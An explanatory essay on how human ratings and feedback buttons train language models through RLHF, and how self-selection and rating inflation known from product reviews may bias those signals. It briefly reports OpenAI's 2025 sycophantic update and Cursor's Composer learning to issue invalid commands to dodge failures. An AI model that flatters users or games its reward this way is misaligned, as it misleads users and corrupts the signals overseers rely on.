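# Self-selection and inflation in the human ratings used to train language models

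## How a rating becomes a training signal

A rating records a person's judgment of an experience as a score, a number of stars, or a thumbs up or down. Online shops and hotel sites publish ratings to help later customers choose. The companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use ratings to change the product itself. When people rate one style of response above another, training makes the preferred style more common for everyone who uses the model afterwards.

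Studies of online reviews have found recurring distortions in ratings. One is self-selection, where the people who choose to rate differ from those who don't, or rate only some of their experiences. Scores also rise over time without a matching rise in quality (rating inflation) and bunch at the top of the scale, where good and excellent items look alike (a ceiling effect). Raters also drift towards the earlier ratings they can see (herding). Whether any of these distortions carry over to a language model depends on how the ratings are turned into a training signal.

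### From judgment to trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This makes it fluent, but predicting a web page is a different task from answering a question well. Developers train the model to answer well in a second phase, called post-training. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI's GPT-3 was turned into a family of models called InstructGPT.

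The team trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, paid annotators wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, annotators ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking gave six to 36 pairs of responses to compare. The team used these pairs to train a reward model (some papers call it a "preference model"), a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which is higher for responses that annotators would probably prefer. The third step needed no human labels. The language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its version from the first step, because hard optimisation against an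 imperfect score tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

The effect was large enough that annotators preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model saves human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, but a person can't watch all the practice of a system that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of it. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict the contractors' choices and used that network to supply the rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the interactions.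 Because the network extrapolates from a few judgments to everything the system tries, a bias in those judgments will also bias the rewards.

### Who supplies the judgments

Annotators are paid to judge model responses and normally must rate every item they are assigned. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 after a screening test. These annotators scored overall quality from 1 to 7, but the team used the scores to evaluate finished models and trained the reward model on rankings. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on rankings as common practice, with scores often kept as extra information. A developer who has only scores can still make pairs by matching the highest-scored response to a prompt with a lower-scored one.

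In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two responses is better without scoring either. Annotators supply most of the comparisons used in training, and their work is expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract, with about six weeks of deliveries, at around half a million dollars. Users also make comparisons when ChatGPT shows them two responses side by side, as it sometimes has, and on Arena, a public site built around such comparisons.

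Button feedback is a thumbs-up, thumbs-down, heart or star that a user chooses to give a response. This volunteered feedback costs the developer almost nothing, but nearly all users stay silent. On Meta's chatbot, a user can hold a finger on a message and pick a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

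Behavioural signals are actions, such as copying a response, that a developer reads as signs of satisfaction though the user did not mean them as ratings. In the code editor Cursor, for example, the Tab model suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn that choice directly into a reward, without a reward model. If the team wants a suggestion to appear only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance, it can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. When the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but a model trained along these lines made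 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Many papers call some of this "implicit feedback", but they mean different things by it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for clicks, copies and skips, and treats ratings as explicit. Han and colleagues apply it to hearts, which users give on purpose. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses it for what people type next, such as a request to label the y-axis of a plot the model has just drawn. Naming the user's action is safer. Hearts and thumbs are button feedback, copying is a behavioural signal, and praise, correction or complaint in a user's next message is conversational feedback.

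### The two losses

To train a reward model on any of these, a developer needs a loss, which is a formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from the human judgments. Training adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible. Developers mostly use two losses.

The one for pairs rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives to two responses to the same prompt. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is

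$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The loss for a pair is −log P, where P is the chance the model gave to the response the person chose, so the loss is largest when the model was confident and wrong. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

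The formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores until the annotators' own written responses averaged zero. For the same reason, an annotator's general leniency doesn't affect a comparison. The drawback is that a comparison doesn't show whether either response was good, and Lambert notes that both can be wrong. The formula also assumes that one number per response is enough, but RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, says that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular among complicated options.

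Binary cross-entropy handles the other case, a single response that a person liked or did not. The reward model outputs a probability p that the response was liked; y is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)\,\big]$$

Han and colleagues at Meta trained two reward models for one system. They trained the first, which scores helpfulness, on annotators' pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained the second, which predicts whether a message will get a heart, on a million chatbot messages with cross-entropy loss. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted messages in the second model's training data to 10%.

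A message without a heart counts as 0 whether the user hated it, enjoyed it or closed the window. Wang and colleagues model this as Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user is satisfied, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act, and Y is the copy or heart that the developer sees. Three of the four combinations of Y\* and T give Y = 0, so they look identical in the logs. Suppose that 60% of users are satisfied with a factual answer and 10% of those users copy it, while 90% are satisfied with a friendly conversational message and 1% of those users copy it. The copy rates are 6% and 0.9%. A reward model that fits these data perfectly will score the factual answer far above the conversational message, although more users were satisfied with the conversational message.

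### What human feedback still does in 2026

RLHF is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it alongside two others. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model grade each response against it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check, while reward models trained on preferences apply almost anywhere but need human judgments and are hard to inspect.

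Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written constitutions for their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions workers who choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from the company's earlier models, data made by vendors and experienced professionals, and, subject to privacy settings, interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. It gives no separate figure for ratings. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

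The weights given to training signals may matter more than their proportions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI combines many reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Human ratings probably matter most where no program can check the answer, as with advice, tone and taste, and there a rater's mood and reasons for rating can also affect the rating most.

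### Three steps behind every rating

People rate a chatbot's answer in the same way they rate a kettle. They first decide whether to rate the experience at all, which is where self-selection enters. Those who do then report a score, which may depend on the scale offered and on the scores others have already left. Inflation and herding enter at this second step.

Annotators mostly don't decide whether to rate an answer, because rating is their job. There are small exceptions. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, and Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that a contractor called incomparable. Annotators judge answers to other people's questions, so they lack the user's experience, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that an annotator's guess at what the user wanted may be wrong. Volunteered feedback comes from people who wanted the answer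 themselves, but only some of them give it.

Bayes' rule gives the size of that cost. Let s be the share of all users who are satisfied with a response. Rating propensity is the probability that an experience leads to a rating; call it a for satisfied users and b for dissatisfied ones. If everyone who rates does so honestly, the share satisfied among raters is

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{rated}) = \frac{a\,s}{a\,s + b\,(1 - s)}$$

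The share of raters who are satisfied equals the true share, s, only when satisfaction makes no difference to the chance of rating. Setting the two shares equal, dividing by s and multiplying out gives a(1 − s) = b(1 − s). As long as some users are dissatisfied, this requires a = b.

In a hypothetical set of a million conversations, 80% are satisfactory. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 3% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer receives 8,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down. The positivity rate, or the share of rated responses that got a thumbs-up, is then 57%. If the 1% and 3% were swapped, it would be 92%. More data would not bring the 57% closer to 80%, because ten million conversations would give the same rate with a smaller margin of error.

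A low response rate doesn't bias the positivity rate by itself. If satisfied users rate with probability a and dissatisfied users with probability b, the odds of satisfaction among raters are the true odds multiplied by a/b, so only the ratio matters. A developer comparing two models can still trust the order of their positivity rates if a/b is the same for both. But the developer can't work out a/b from the thumbs alone. A positivity rate of 57% could come from a model that satisfies 57% of its users, if all of them are equally likely to rate, or from one that satisfies 80%, if its dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate as its satisfied ones.

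Developers can sometimes use other records to correct for missing ratings. Statisticians call ratings "missing at random" if, among cases that match on everything the developer has recorded, the chance of a rating doesn't depend on what the rating would have been. Despite the name, the gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose half of all conversations are about code and half are about writing. Coders are satisfied 60% of the time and rate 4% of their conversations, while writers are satisfied 90% of the time and rate 1%. Within each group, satisfied and unsatisfied users rate equally often. Because coders are over-represented in the pooled ratings, 66% of those ratings are positive, although users are satisfied in 75% of all conversations. A developer who knows the topics can correct this by calculating the satisfaction rate for each group and weighting it by the group's share of all conversations.

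Ratings are missing not at random if, after accounting for everything on record, the chance that a rating is missing still depends on what it would have been. Reweighting by topic then leaves an error of unknown size. We can't tell from the collected ratings whether others are missing in this way, because we would need to know the ratings nobody gave. Product reviews give reason to suspect that they are, because review scores follow a familiar J shape, with many at the top, some at the bottom and few in the middle.

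A training process can also cause bad scores to go missing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on live use and at first discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor could fix this by counting each invalid command as a failure, but there is no comparable fix when a user closes the window without leaving a rating.

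## Who writes product reviews, and after which experiences

The review scores of a typical Amazon product show the J shape clearly. In *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) gathered more than four million Amazon reviews of about 80,000 books, DVDs and videos. In each category, between 72% and 78% of reviews gave four or five stars. When they tested each product with at least 20 reviews separately, about 90% failed a statistical test for having a single peak. Even products that averaged about three stars tended to have two peaks, so a three-star average on Amazon usually means that reviewers disagree rather than that they all found the product ordinary.

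Hu and colleagues proposed that the shape of the ratings distribution comes from self-selection at two points, which Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) call acquisition bias and underreporting bias. They doubted that customers really do love or hate what they buy, partly because nearly everything on sale would then have to be outstanding. Acquisition bias arises because people mostly buy things they already expect to like, so those who would have disliked a product seldom get the chance to review it. This makes the distribution lopsided and raises the average. Underreporting bias arises after the purchase, when buyers with strong feelings write reviews and lukewarm buyers don't bother. It leaves few middling ratings and can move the average up, down or hardly at all.

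Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle.

| | Buyers | Chance of reviewing | Reviews | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 600 | 5% | 30 | 70% |
| Lukewarm | 300 | 1% | 3 | 7% |
| Displeased | 100 | 10% | 10 | 23% |

The kettle gets 43 reviews. Lukewarm buyers make up 30% of customers but only 7% of reviewers, while displeased buyers make up 10% of customers and 23% of reviewers. If pleased buyers give five stars, lukewarm ones three and displeased ones one, the average would be 4.0 across all 1,000 buyers and 3.9 across the 43 reviewers. The distribution of ratings is badly distorted, but the average is nearly right because the extra praise and the extra complaints happen to cancel out. They would not cancel out if displeased buyers reviewed at the same 5% rate as pleased ones, and the reviewers' average would then be 4.3. The other 957 buyers leave no score, though silence can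 also be informative, as it is on eBay.

Suppose another 1,000 shoppers looked at the kettle but didn't buy it, and that 200 of them would have been pleased with it, 400 lukewarm and 400 displeased. The average across all 2,000 people would be 3.3. Persuading every buyer to write a review would correct the average rating from 3.9 to 4.0, but wouldn't bring it closer to 3.3.

Whether the gap between 4.0 and 3.3 counts as an error depends on who uses the number. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) point out that a shopper who already wants the product may care only about the opinions of people who wanted it too. But a reward model's scores affect the answers everyone gets, including people quite unlike the raters.

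Hu and colleagues tried to observe the missing reviews directly. They gave a randomly chosen music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, to 66 students and asked them to rate it on a website built to resemble Amazon's. The 60 who did gave it a mean score of 3.12, and their scores had a single peak, with only 3% giving five stars and 7% giving one. On Amazon the same CD averaged 3.54, and nearly half of reviewers gave it five stars while 17% gave it one. Students who felt more strongly about the CD said they would be more willing to review it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62).

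The students were much like the paid annotators who rate model responses, since they hadn't picked the item and nearly all of them rated it. But they neither bought the CD nor volunteered a review, so the experiment removed acquisition bias and underreporting bias together and can't show how much each contributed to the 0.42-star gap with Amazon. It also compared two different groups on a single CD. Students with no interest in the singer may simply have had milder opinions than the people who paid for the album, in which case Amazon's J-shaped distribution partly reflected real opinions.

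### Buyers who expect to be pleased

Acquisition bias needs no dishonesty and no silence. Kramer (2007), in *Self-Selection Bias in Reputation Systems*, derives it from two mild assumptions. Let E mean that a person expects to be satisfied with a product, R that the person chooses it, and S that the person would in fact be satisfied. The assumptions are that people who expect satisfaction are more likely to choose the product, and that their expectations are right more often than chance. If expectations are the only link between choosing and enjoying, the share of choosers who are satisfied is

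$$P(S \mid R) = P(S \mid E)\,P(E \mid R) + P(S \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E \mid R)$$

P(S | R) is a weighted average of two satisfaction rates, a high one among people who expected to be pleased and a low one among people who didn't. The first group is more common among choosers than in the population, so the high rate gets more weight and P(S | R) is higher than P(S). The score is therefore too high for the population even if every chooser rates honestly.

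In Kramer's example, 100 people consider a product and each guesses with 80% accuracy whether they would like it. Fifty expect to like it and buy it, and 40 of them do like it. Of the 50 who don't buy it, ten would have liked it. The ratings are therefore 80% positive, although only 50% of the whole group would like the product. Better information widens this gap, because with perfect foresight only people who would like the product would buy it, and every review would be positive. If the inflated ratings then lead ten of the doubters to buy the product, and only two of those like it, satisfaction among buyers drops to 42 out of 60, or 70%.

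Kramer also calculates the average rating at which such a process settles. Suppose that the population's satisfaction is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that people predict their own satisfaction perfectly, and that the share who buy equals the current average rating. If the keenest fraction f buys, their average satisfaction is 1 − f/2. Setting f equal to the rating r gives r = 1 − r/2, so r = 2/3. The rating settles at 67 out of 100, although the population's average satisfaction is 50. The path to this rating depends on who rates first. If ten enthusiasts start with perfect scores, the next group of 100 all buy, their average satisfaction is only 50, and the running average falls to 54.5 before climbing back towards 67.

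Kramer offered this as a hypothesis and had little evidence for it. Netflix ratings averaged 3.6 out of 5 and Amazon's book ratings 3.9, both above the midpoint, but good films and books would produce that too. Kramer also conceded that fans might be harsher judges than everyone else.

Ratings over time offer a better test, because a product's early buyers are often its keenest. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, built a model in which each buyer knows some things about a product beforehand, such as a book's author, but learns its quality only by using it. In the model, how ratings change depends on the correlation between how much the known features attract a person and how good that person finds the product. When the correlation is positive, as with fans of an author, ratings start too high and fall as ordinary readers arrive. When it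 is negative, ratings start low and rise. This may happen with some business software, whose early buyers may be unusually sensitive to defects. With no correlation, the average should stay flat.

Li and Hitt followed the ratings of 2,203 hardback books on Amazon, using about 135,000 reviews posted before each paperback came out. The average book's rating started 0.42 stars above its long-run level of 3.89 and lost half of that excess in four to five weeks. Ratings fell for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no clear trend for 11%. They were more likely to fall for books by authors with many earlier titles, who presumably have more fans. Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which might have come from the author's friends, barely changed the overall curve.

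About a quarter of the books whose ratings fell (427 of 1,560) dropped below their long-run level before recovering, much as in Kramer's example of the ten enthusiasts. The dip came between the sixth and nineteenth weeks and averaged 0.16 stars. Li and Hitt attribute it to later readers who took the fans' scores at face value, bought the book and were disappointed.

None of this measures readers' tastes. The number of earlier books is a proxy for fandom, and scores could fall for other reasons, such as later raters reacting to the ratings they see. Bondi and Rossi, in *Online Reviews*, treat the expectations people form before consumption as a separate component of a rating, alongside quality, taste and the decision to review. High early scores could therefore raise expectations and disappoint later readers who share the fans' tastes. Some of the trends in single books are also probably chance,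 because Li and Hitt fitted them to running averages, which drift smoothly even when individual scores are random. Chance would produce about as many rising trends as falling ones, though, and falling trends were nearly four times as common. The decline is real for books of this kind, but the evidence that early buyers' tastes cause it is only suggestive.

### Buyers who keep quiet

The evidence for underreporting bias is stronger, because researchers can hold the purchase fixed and vary only the decision to review. Schoenmueller and colleagues ran two such experiments with master's students, 149 reviewing restaurants and 158 reviewing books. They randomly assigned some students to review the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read. The others reviewed one they had reviewed before or, if they had never reviewed any, the one they would be most likely to review. Ratings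 of the most recent experience peaked at four stars, while ratings of the experiences students chose clustered at one and five.

Everyone in both groups had chosen the restaurant or the book, so acquisition bias can't explain the difference. The underlying mix of good and bad meals can't explain it either, since the assignment was random. Students might have picked older experiences that had become more extreme in memory, but the difference remained when the researchers took the time elapsed into account. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is on a real site, where most people review nothing. When students couldn't choose which experience to review, more ratings fell in the middle of the scale, but the scores still peaked at four stars and stayed well above three. Acquisition bias would produce such high scores, but so would a city with good restaurants.

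The same team looked for the effect in more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They defined polarity as the share of scores at the two ends of the scale, which on a five-star site means one and five stars. Evenly spread scores would give 40%. More than two-thirds of the platforms exceeded 40%, including Amazon and Airbnb, but MovieLens, Netflix and the beer site RateBeer were below 30%. The J-shape is therefore common but not universal, and earlier researchers had probably overestimated how widespread it is because they studied Amazon so often.

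Across platforms, the average number of reviews per reviewer accounted for 39% of the variation in polarity. Someone who rates hundreds of films is presumably rating most of what they watch, while someone with two reviews has picked two occasions out of many. The 39% figure comes from only 25 platforms, which differ in dozens of ways, so it is a hint at most. Schoenmueller and colleagues therefore also compared reviewers of the same restaurants on Yelp. Among the least frequent quarter of reviewers, 57% of scores were one or five stars, compared with 36% among the most frequent quarter. The infrequent reviewers' scores were more extreme at 79% of nearly 37,000 restaurants.

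*Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) found the same division in Yelp's public data. People with only a few ratings mostly gave five stars, with a second peak at one star. After about five ratings, four stars became the most common. Stoikov and colleagues conclude that underreporting probably fades as people get used to the site, while acquisition bias may remain.

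Comparing people who review the same restaurant rules out differences between restaurants as an explanation, but not differences between people. Frequent reviewers might be calmer by temperament, or might have eaten enough mediocre meals to make finer distinctions. To check, Schoenmueller and colleagues surveyed 95 Yelp reviewers about how often they ate out. The number of reviews a person wrote per month explained 74% of the variation in the share of restaurant visits they reviewed. How often they ate out was related only weakly, if at all, to how extreme their scores were. This supports selectiveness as the explanation, though a survey of 95 people can't rule out temperament.

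They also ruled out imitation of earlier raters as an explanation for the J-shaped distribution of ratings. A product's first reviewer has no earlier ratings to follow, yet the scores in the first reviews of 2.3 million books on Amazon and about 80,000 restaurants on Yelp were already polarised.

A further test shows that self-selection makes ratings less informative about sales. The researchers asked 146 people to rate popular songs they knew, and compared these ratings with Amazon's for 39 of the songs. The survey averages explained 17% of the variation in the songs' sales ranks on Amazon, while Amazon's own averages explained 0.4%. The sample was small, and the survey respondents may not have resembled Amazon's music customers.

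### Reviews people write on request

Another approach is to ask ordinary buyers for reviews and compare their scores with those of volunteers. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) used the full review histories of four large online retailers, which contained about 239,000 reviews of 27,600 products. Some reviewers had gone to the retailer's website on their own initiative, while others had answered an email asking about a recent purchase. The spontaneous reviews averaged 3.88 stars and the prompted ones 4.3.

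Prompted reviewers gave more fours and fives and far fewer ones and twos than unprompted reviewers, but about the same share of threes. At these shops, the silent majority of buyers seems to have been fairly satisfied rather than lukewarm, and unhappy customers were the most likely to review without being asked. The invented kettle example follows the same pattern, with displeased buyers reviewing at twice the rate of pleased ones.

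Spontaneous scores fell by about 0.0125 stars with each further review of a product, so the twentieth was roughly a quarter of a star below the first. Prompted scores stayed flat. If spontaneous scores fell only because later buyers were harder to please than the early buyers Li and Hitt describe, prompted scores should have fallen too, unless people who answer emails differ from other customers. But spontaneous reviewers could see the existing ratings while they wrote, and prompted reviewers went to a page that displayed none. Prompted scores could have stayed flat because the reviewers were not self-selected, because earlier scores did not influence them, or for both reasons.

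The comparison is weaker than its size suggests, because nobody assigned customers to one group or the other. Everyone who got an email had bought the product, whereas almost none of the spontaneous reviews carried a "verified buyer" label. Some of those reviews may have been fake, which *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) treats as a separate source of bias from selection. People could also ignore the email, so the 4.3 is still an average over volunteers, though less determined ones. However, when retailers began sending the emails, the number and scores of spontaneous reviews did not change, which suggests that the emails reached people who would otherwise not have left a review.

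Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, randomly assigned customers of a large European travel site to get a reminder to review their hotel one, two, five or nine days after their trip. Customers who had received the reminder wrote 10% fewer extreme reviews than customers who had been home equally long but were still waiting for it. The two groups had, on average, stayed in equally good hotels, so real differences in satisfaction can't explain the gap. Karaman (2020), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, also found that asking for reviews made the scores less extreme.

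Brandes and colleagues used the result to choose between explanations of why lukewarm customers stay silent. The usual account is that people get more out of sharing a strong opinion. Under that account, their model predicts that a reminder should raise the proportion of extreme reviews. They proposed instead that people with moderate experiences forget, or move on, sooner. In each period a customer posts a review with probability r, and one who doesn't post drops out for good with probability φ. The chance that the customer ever posts is

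$$\frac{r}{1 - (1 - r)(1 - \varphi)}$$

Suppose every customer has a 5% chance of posting a review on any day while they are still thinking about the trip. If 10% of those with extreme experiences stop thinking about it each day, compared with 50% of those with moderate ones, about 34% of the extreme group will eventually post and under 10% of the moderate group. A reminder brings back some of the people who had stopped thinking about the trip, mostly those with moderate experiences. The experiment fits this account and is the most convincing evidence that selection contributes to the J-shape. However, most of the extreme reviews remain even with a reminder. Some of them must come from guests who loved or hated their hotel, and the opinions of people who ignored the reminder remain unknown.

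### The same listeners, with and without a choice

In all these comparisons, at least one group chose the product, and usually also when to rate it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, removed both choices for a single set of people. Listeners to Yahoo!'s internet radio service could rate each song from one to five as it played. In 2006 the researchers invited listeners to a study and gave each participant ten songs to rate, drawn at random from a fixed list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. For 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs on that list, the researchers could compare these ratings with the ones the same people had chosen to give.

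Fours and fives were many times scarcer among the random songs than among the songs people had chosen to rate. People might have scored more harshly in a study than at home, so the researchers checked about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song both ways, and the scores agreed well. The difference therefore lay mainly in which songs people rated. Comparing each listener's ratings with their own also removes the differences in temperament or generosity that complicate the CD experiment and the email study.

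The gap still reflects both acquisition (which songs listeners heard) and underreporting (which of those they left unrated). Listeners' ratings influenced what their stations played, so they heard more of what they liked. A questionnaire gave some evidence of underreporting. Of those surveyed, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs that left them neutral. Most respondents (65%) said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

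Marlin and colleagues caution that the difference between the two sets of scores doesn't prove that the ratings were missing not at random, because the gaps might be predictable from data the service already had. For example, if a listener's past ratings show a love of jazz and the station responds by playing jazz, the service could predict from those ratings that the listener won't rate heavy metal. The questionnaire answers are evidence against this explanation, since they link the decision to rate a song to the listener's opinion of it. But the answers reflect what listeners believed about their habits, and the study didn't observe which songs people heard and left unrated.

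## Which chatbot users press the feedback buttons

Unlike the Yahoo! researchers, a company that runs a chatbot can see every answer that users left unrated. Nearly all answers go unrated. Users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to about one message in a thousand, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of turns in a Google coding assistant.

At rates this low, a small share of users can supply most of the ratings. Suppose 1% of users rate a fifth of the messages they get, everyone else rates one message in a thousand, and all of them use the chatbot equally. About 0.3% of messages then get a rating, and two-thirds of those ratings come from the 1%. You can't detect this from the overall rate, because it would also be 0.3% if every user rated three messages in a thousand.

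### The people behind the thumbs

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed ChatGPT users online about their feedback. They ran the survey in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, and kept 526 responses. They recruited some respondents by posting links on their own social media accounts, on a ChatGPT Discord server and in forums popular with programmers, such as GitHub, Hugging Face and Kaggle. To reach people outside the AI world, they also used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Prolific members first answered two screening questions, about whether they used chatbots and whether they had submitted feedback.

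More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 72% used ChatGPT at least weekly. About four in ten had used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT, and a fifth worked or had worked in the field.

About 84% of respondents had given feedback in at least one of the three ways that ChatGPT offered. Thumbs were the most common (76%), followed by saying whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the original (63%) and writing a comment (29%). These percentages don't estimate how common feedback is among all users, because the survey targeted people who gave it.

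More than half of those who had pressed a thumb (53%) said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the logs. Suppose these 213 people pressed one thumb in half of their sessions, the other 313 respondents never pressed any, everyone used ChatGPT equally often, and each session had six answers. More than 3% of all answers would then be rated, over five times the Google rate. The survey probably reached people who rate unusually often, and people may also overestimate how often they rate.

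Daily users were more likely than others to have pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The link was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Part of it may arise because heavy users see more answers, even if they are no more inclined to rate any given one. Someone who rates one answer in 200 has about a 10% chance of having rated anything after 20 answers, and a 99% chance after 1,000. Heavy users still contribute more of the ratings, which is a problem for a developer who wants to please the average user.

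Having used AI tools before ChatGPT was associated with writing comments (V = 0.15) rather than clicking thumbs, perhaps because a comment requires some idea of what went wrong, while a thumbs rating takes one click. The kinds of feedback people gave otherwise differed little between demographic groups, although comments were more common in some regions than others.

The survey also reached 78 people who had not used any of the three features. The most common reason, given by 27 of them, was that they didn't know the option existed. Theories about product reviews don't cover this case, since they assume that silent customers could have left a review and chose not to. Being unaware of the buttons biases the positivity rate only if it is more common among either satisfied or dissatisfied users. People who use a chatbot every day have more chances to notice the buttons, and they presumably like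 it more than people who tried it twice. But annoyed users may go looking for somewhere to complain. Twenty-seven people are too few to show which effect is larger.

The 152 respondents who had written comments most often named contributing to AI development as their main reason. Commenting on a particular use, reporting bugs and suggesting features came next, and raising social or ethical concerns came last. Only 11% had heard back from OpenAI, so most had little reason to expect a reply. People who see rating as a contribution may rate ordinary answers as well as extreme ones, much as frequent Yelp reviewers give more middling scores. If so, their ratings would reflect their own experiences more fairly, but the people who rate would still be an unrepresentative sample of users.

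Cooper and Zafiroglu acknowledge that their respondents don't represent ChatGPT users, or even the users who give feedback. In spring 2023, surveys found that only 14% to 16% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. The early users were disproportionately men, but that gap had narrowed dramatically, and use was growing faster in lower-income countries. OpenAI's summary of the research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives a figure of 700 million weekly users. Today's raters may therefore be quite different from the people surveyed in 2023, who were rating an early product.

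Individual users also change what they ask over time. Deming (2025), who co-wrote the study, reports in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane...* that messages unrelated to work rose from about half of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. More than two-thirds of the growth in such messages came from changing habits within groups of users who had joined at the same time, rather than from new users. So even a complete list of the people who press the feedback buttons would not show which of their conversations they rate.

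### The conversations that get a thumb

Sharma and colleagues used rated Claude conversations to study trends over time because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. They sampled 563,612 conversations in which a user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, taking about 42,857 from each month between October 2024 and October 2025 and fewer from November.

| Month | Positivity rate | Month | Positivity rate |
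|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | 75.7% | May 2025 | 81.5% |
| Nov 2024 | 73.4% | Jun 2025 | 82.3% |
| Dec 2024 | 72.8% | Jul 2025 | 83.7% |
| Jan 2025 | 77.1% | Aug 2025 | 83.5% |
| Feb 2025 | 79.4% | Sep 2025 | 81.2% |
| Mar 2025 | 80.8% | Oct 2025 | 83.7% |
| Apr 2025 | 81.7% | Nov 2025 (part) | 83.6% |

The overall thumbs-up rate was 79.8%, slightly above the share of Amazon reviews that gave four or five stars. Thumbs can't reproduce the J shape of star ratings, though, because they have no middle option, so a lukewarm user who wants to rate has to choose up or down.

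Between December 2024 and October 2025, the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings rose from 2.7 to 5.1. Claude may have improved, or the mix of users who gave ratings may have changed. For example, the same rise would appear if 90% of users were satisfied throughout, but dissatisfied users went from being 3.4 times as likely to rate as satisfied users to 1.8 times as likely. The monthly samples are equal in size, so they don't show whether people pressed the buttons more or less often, and we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

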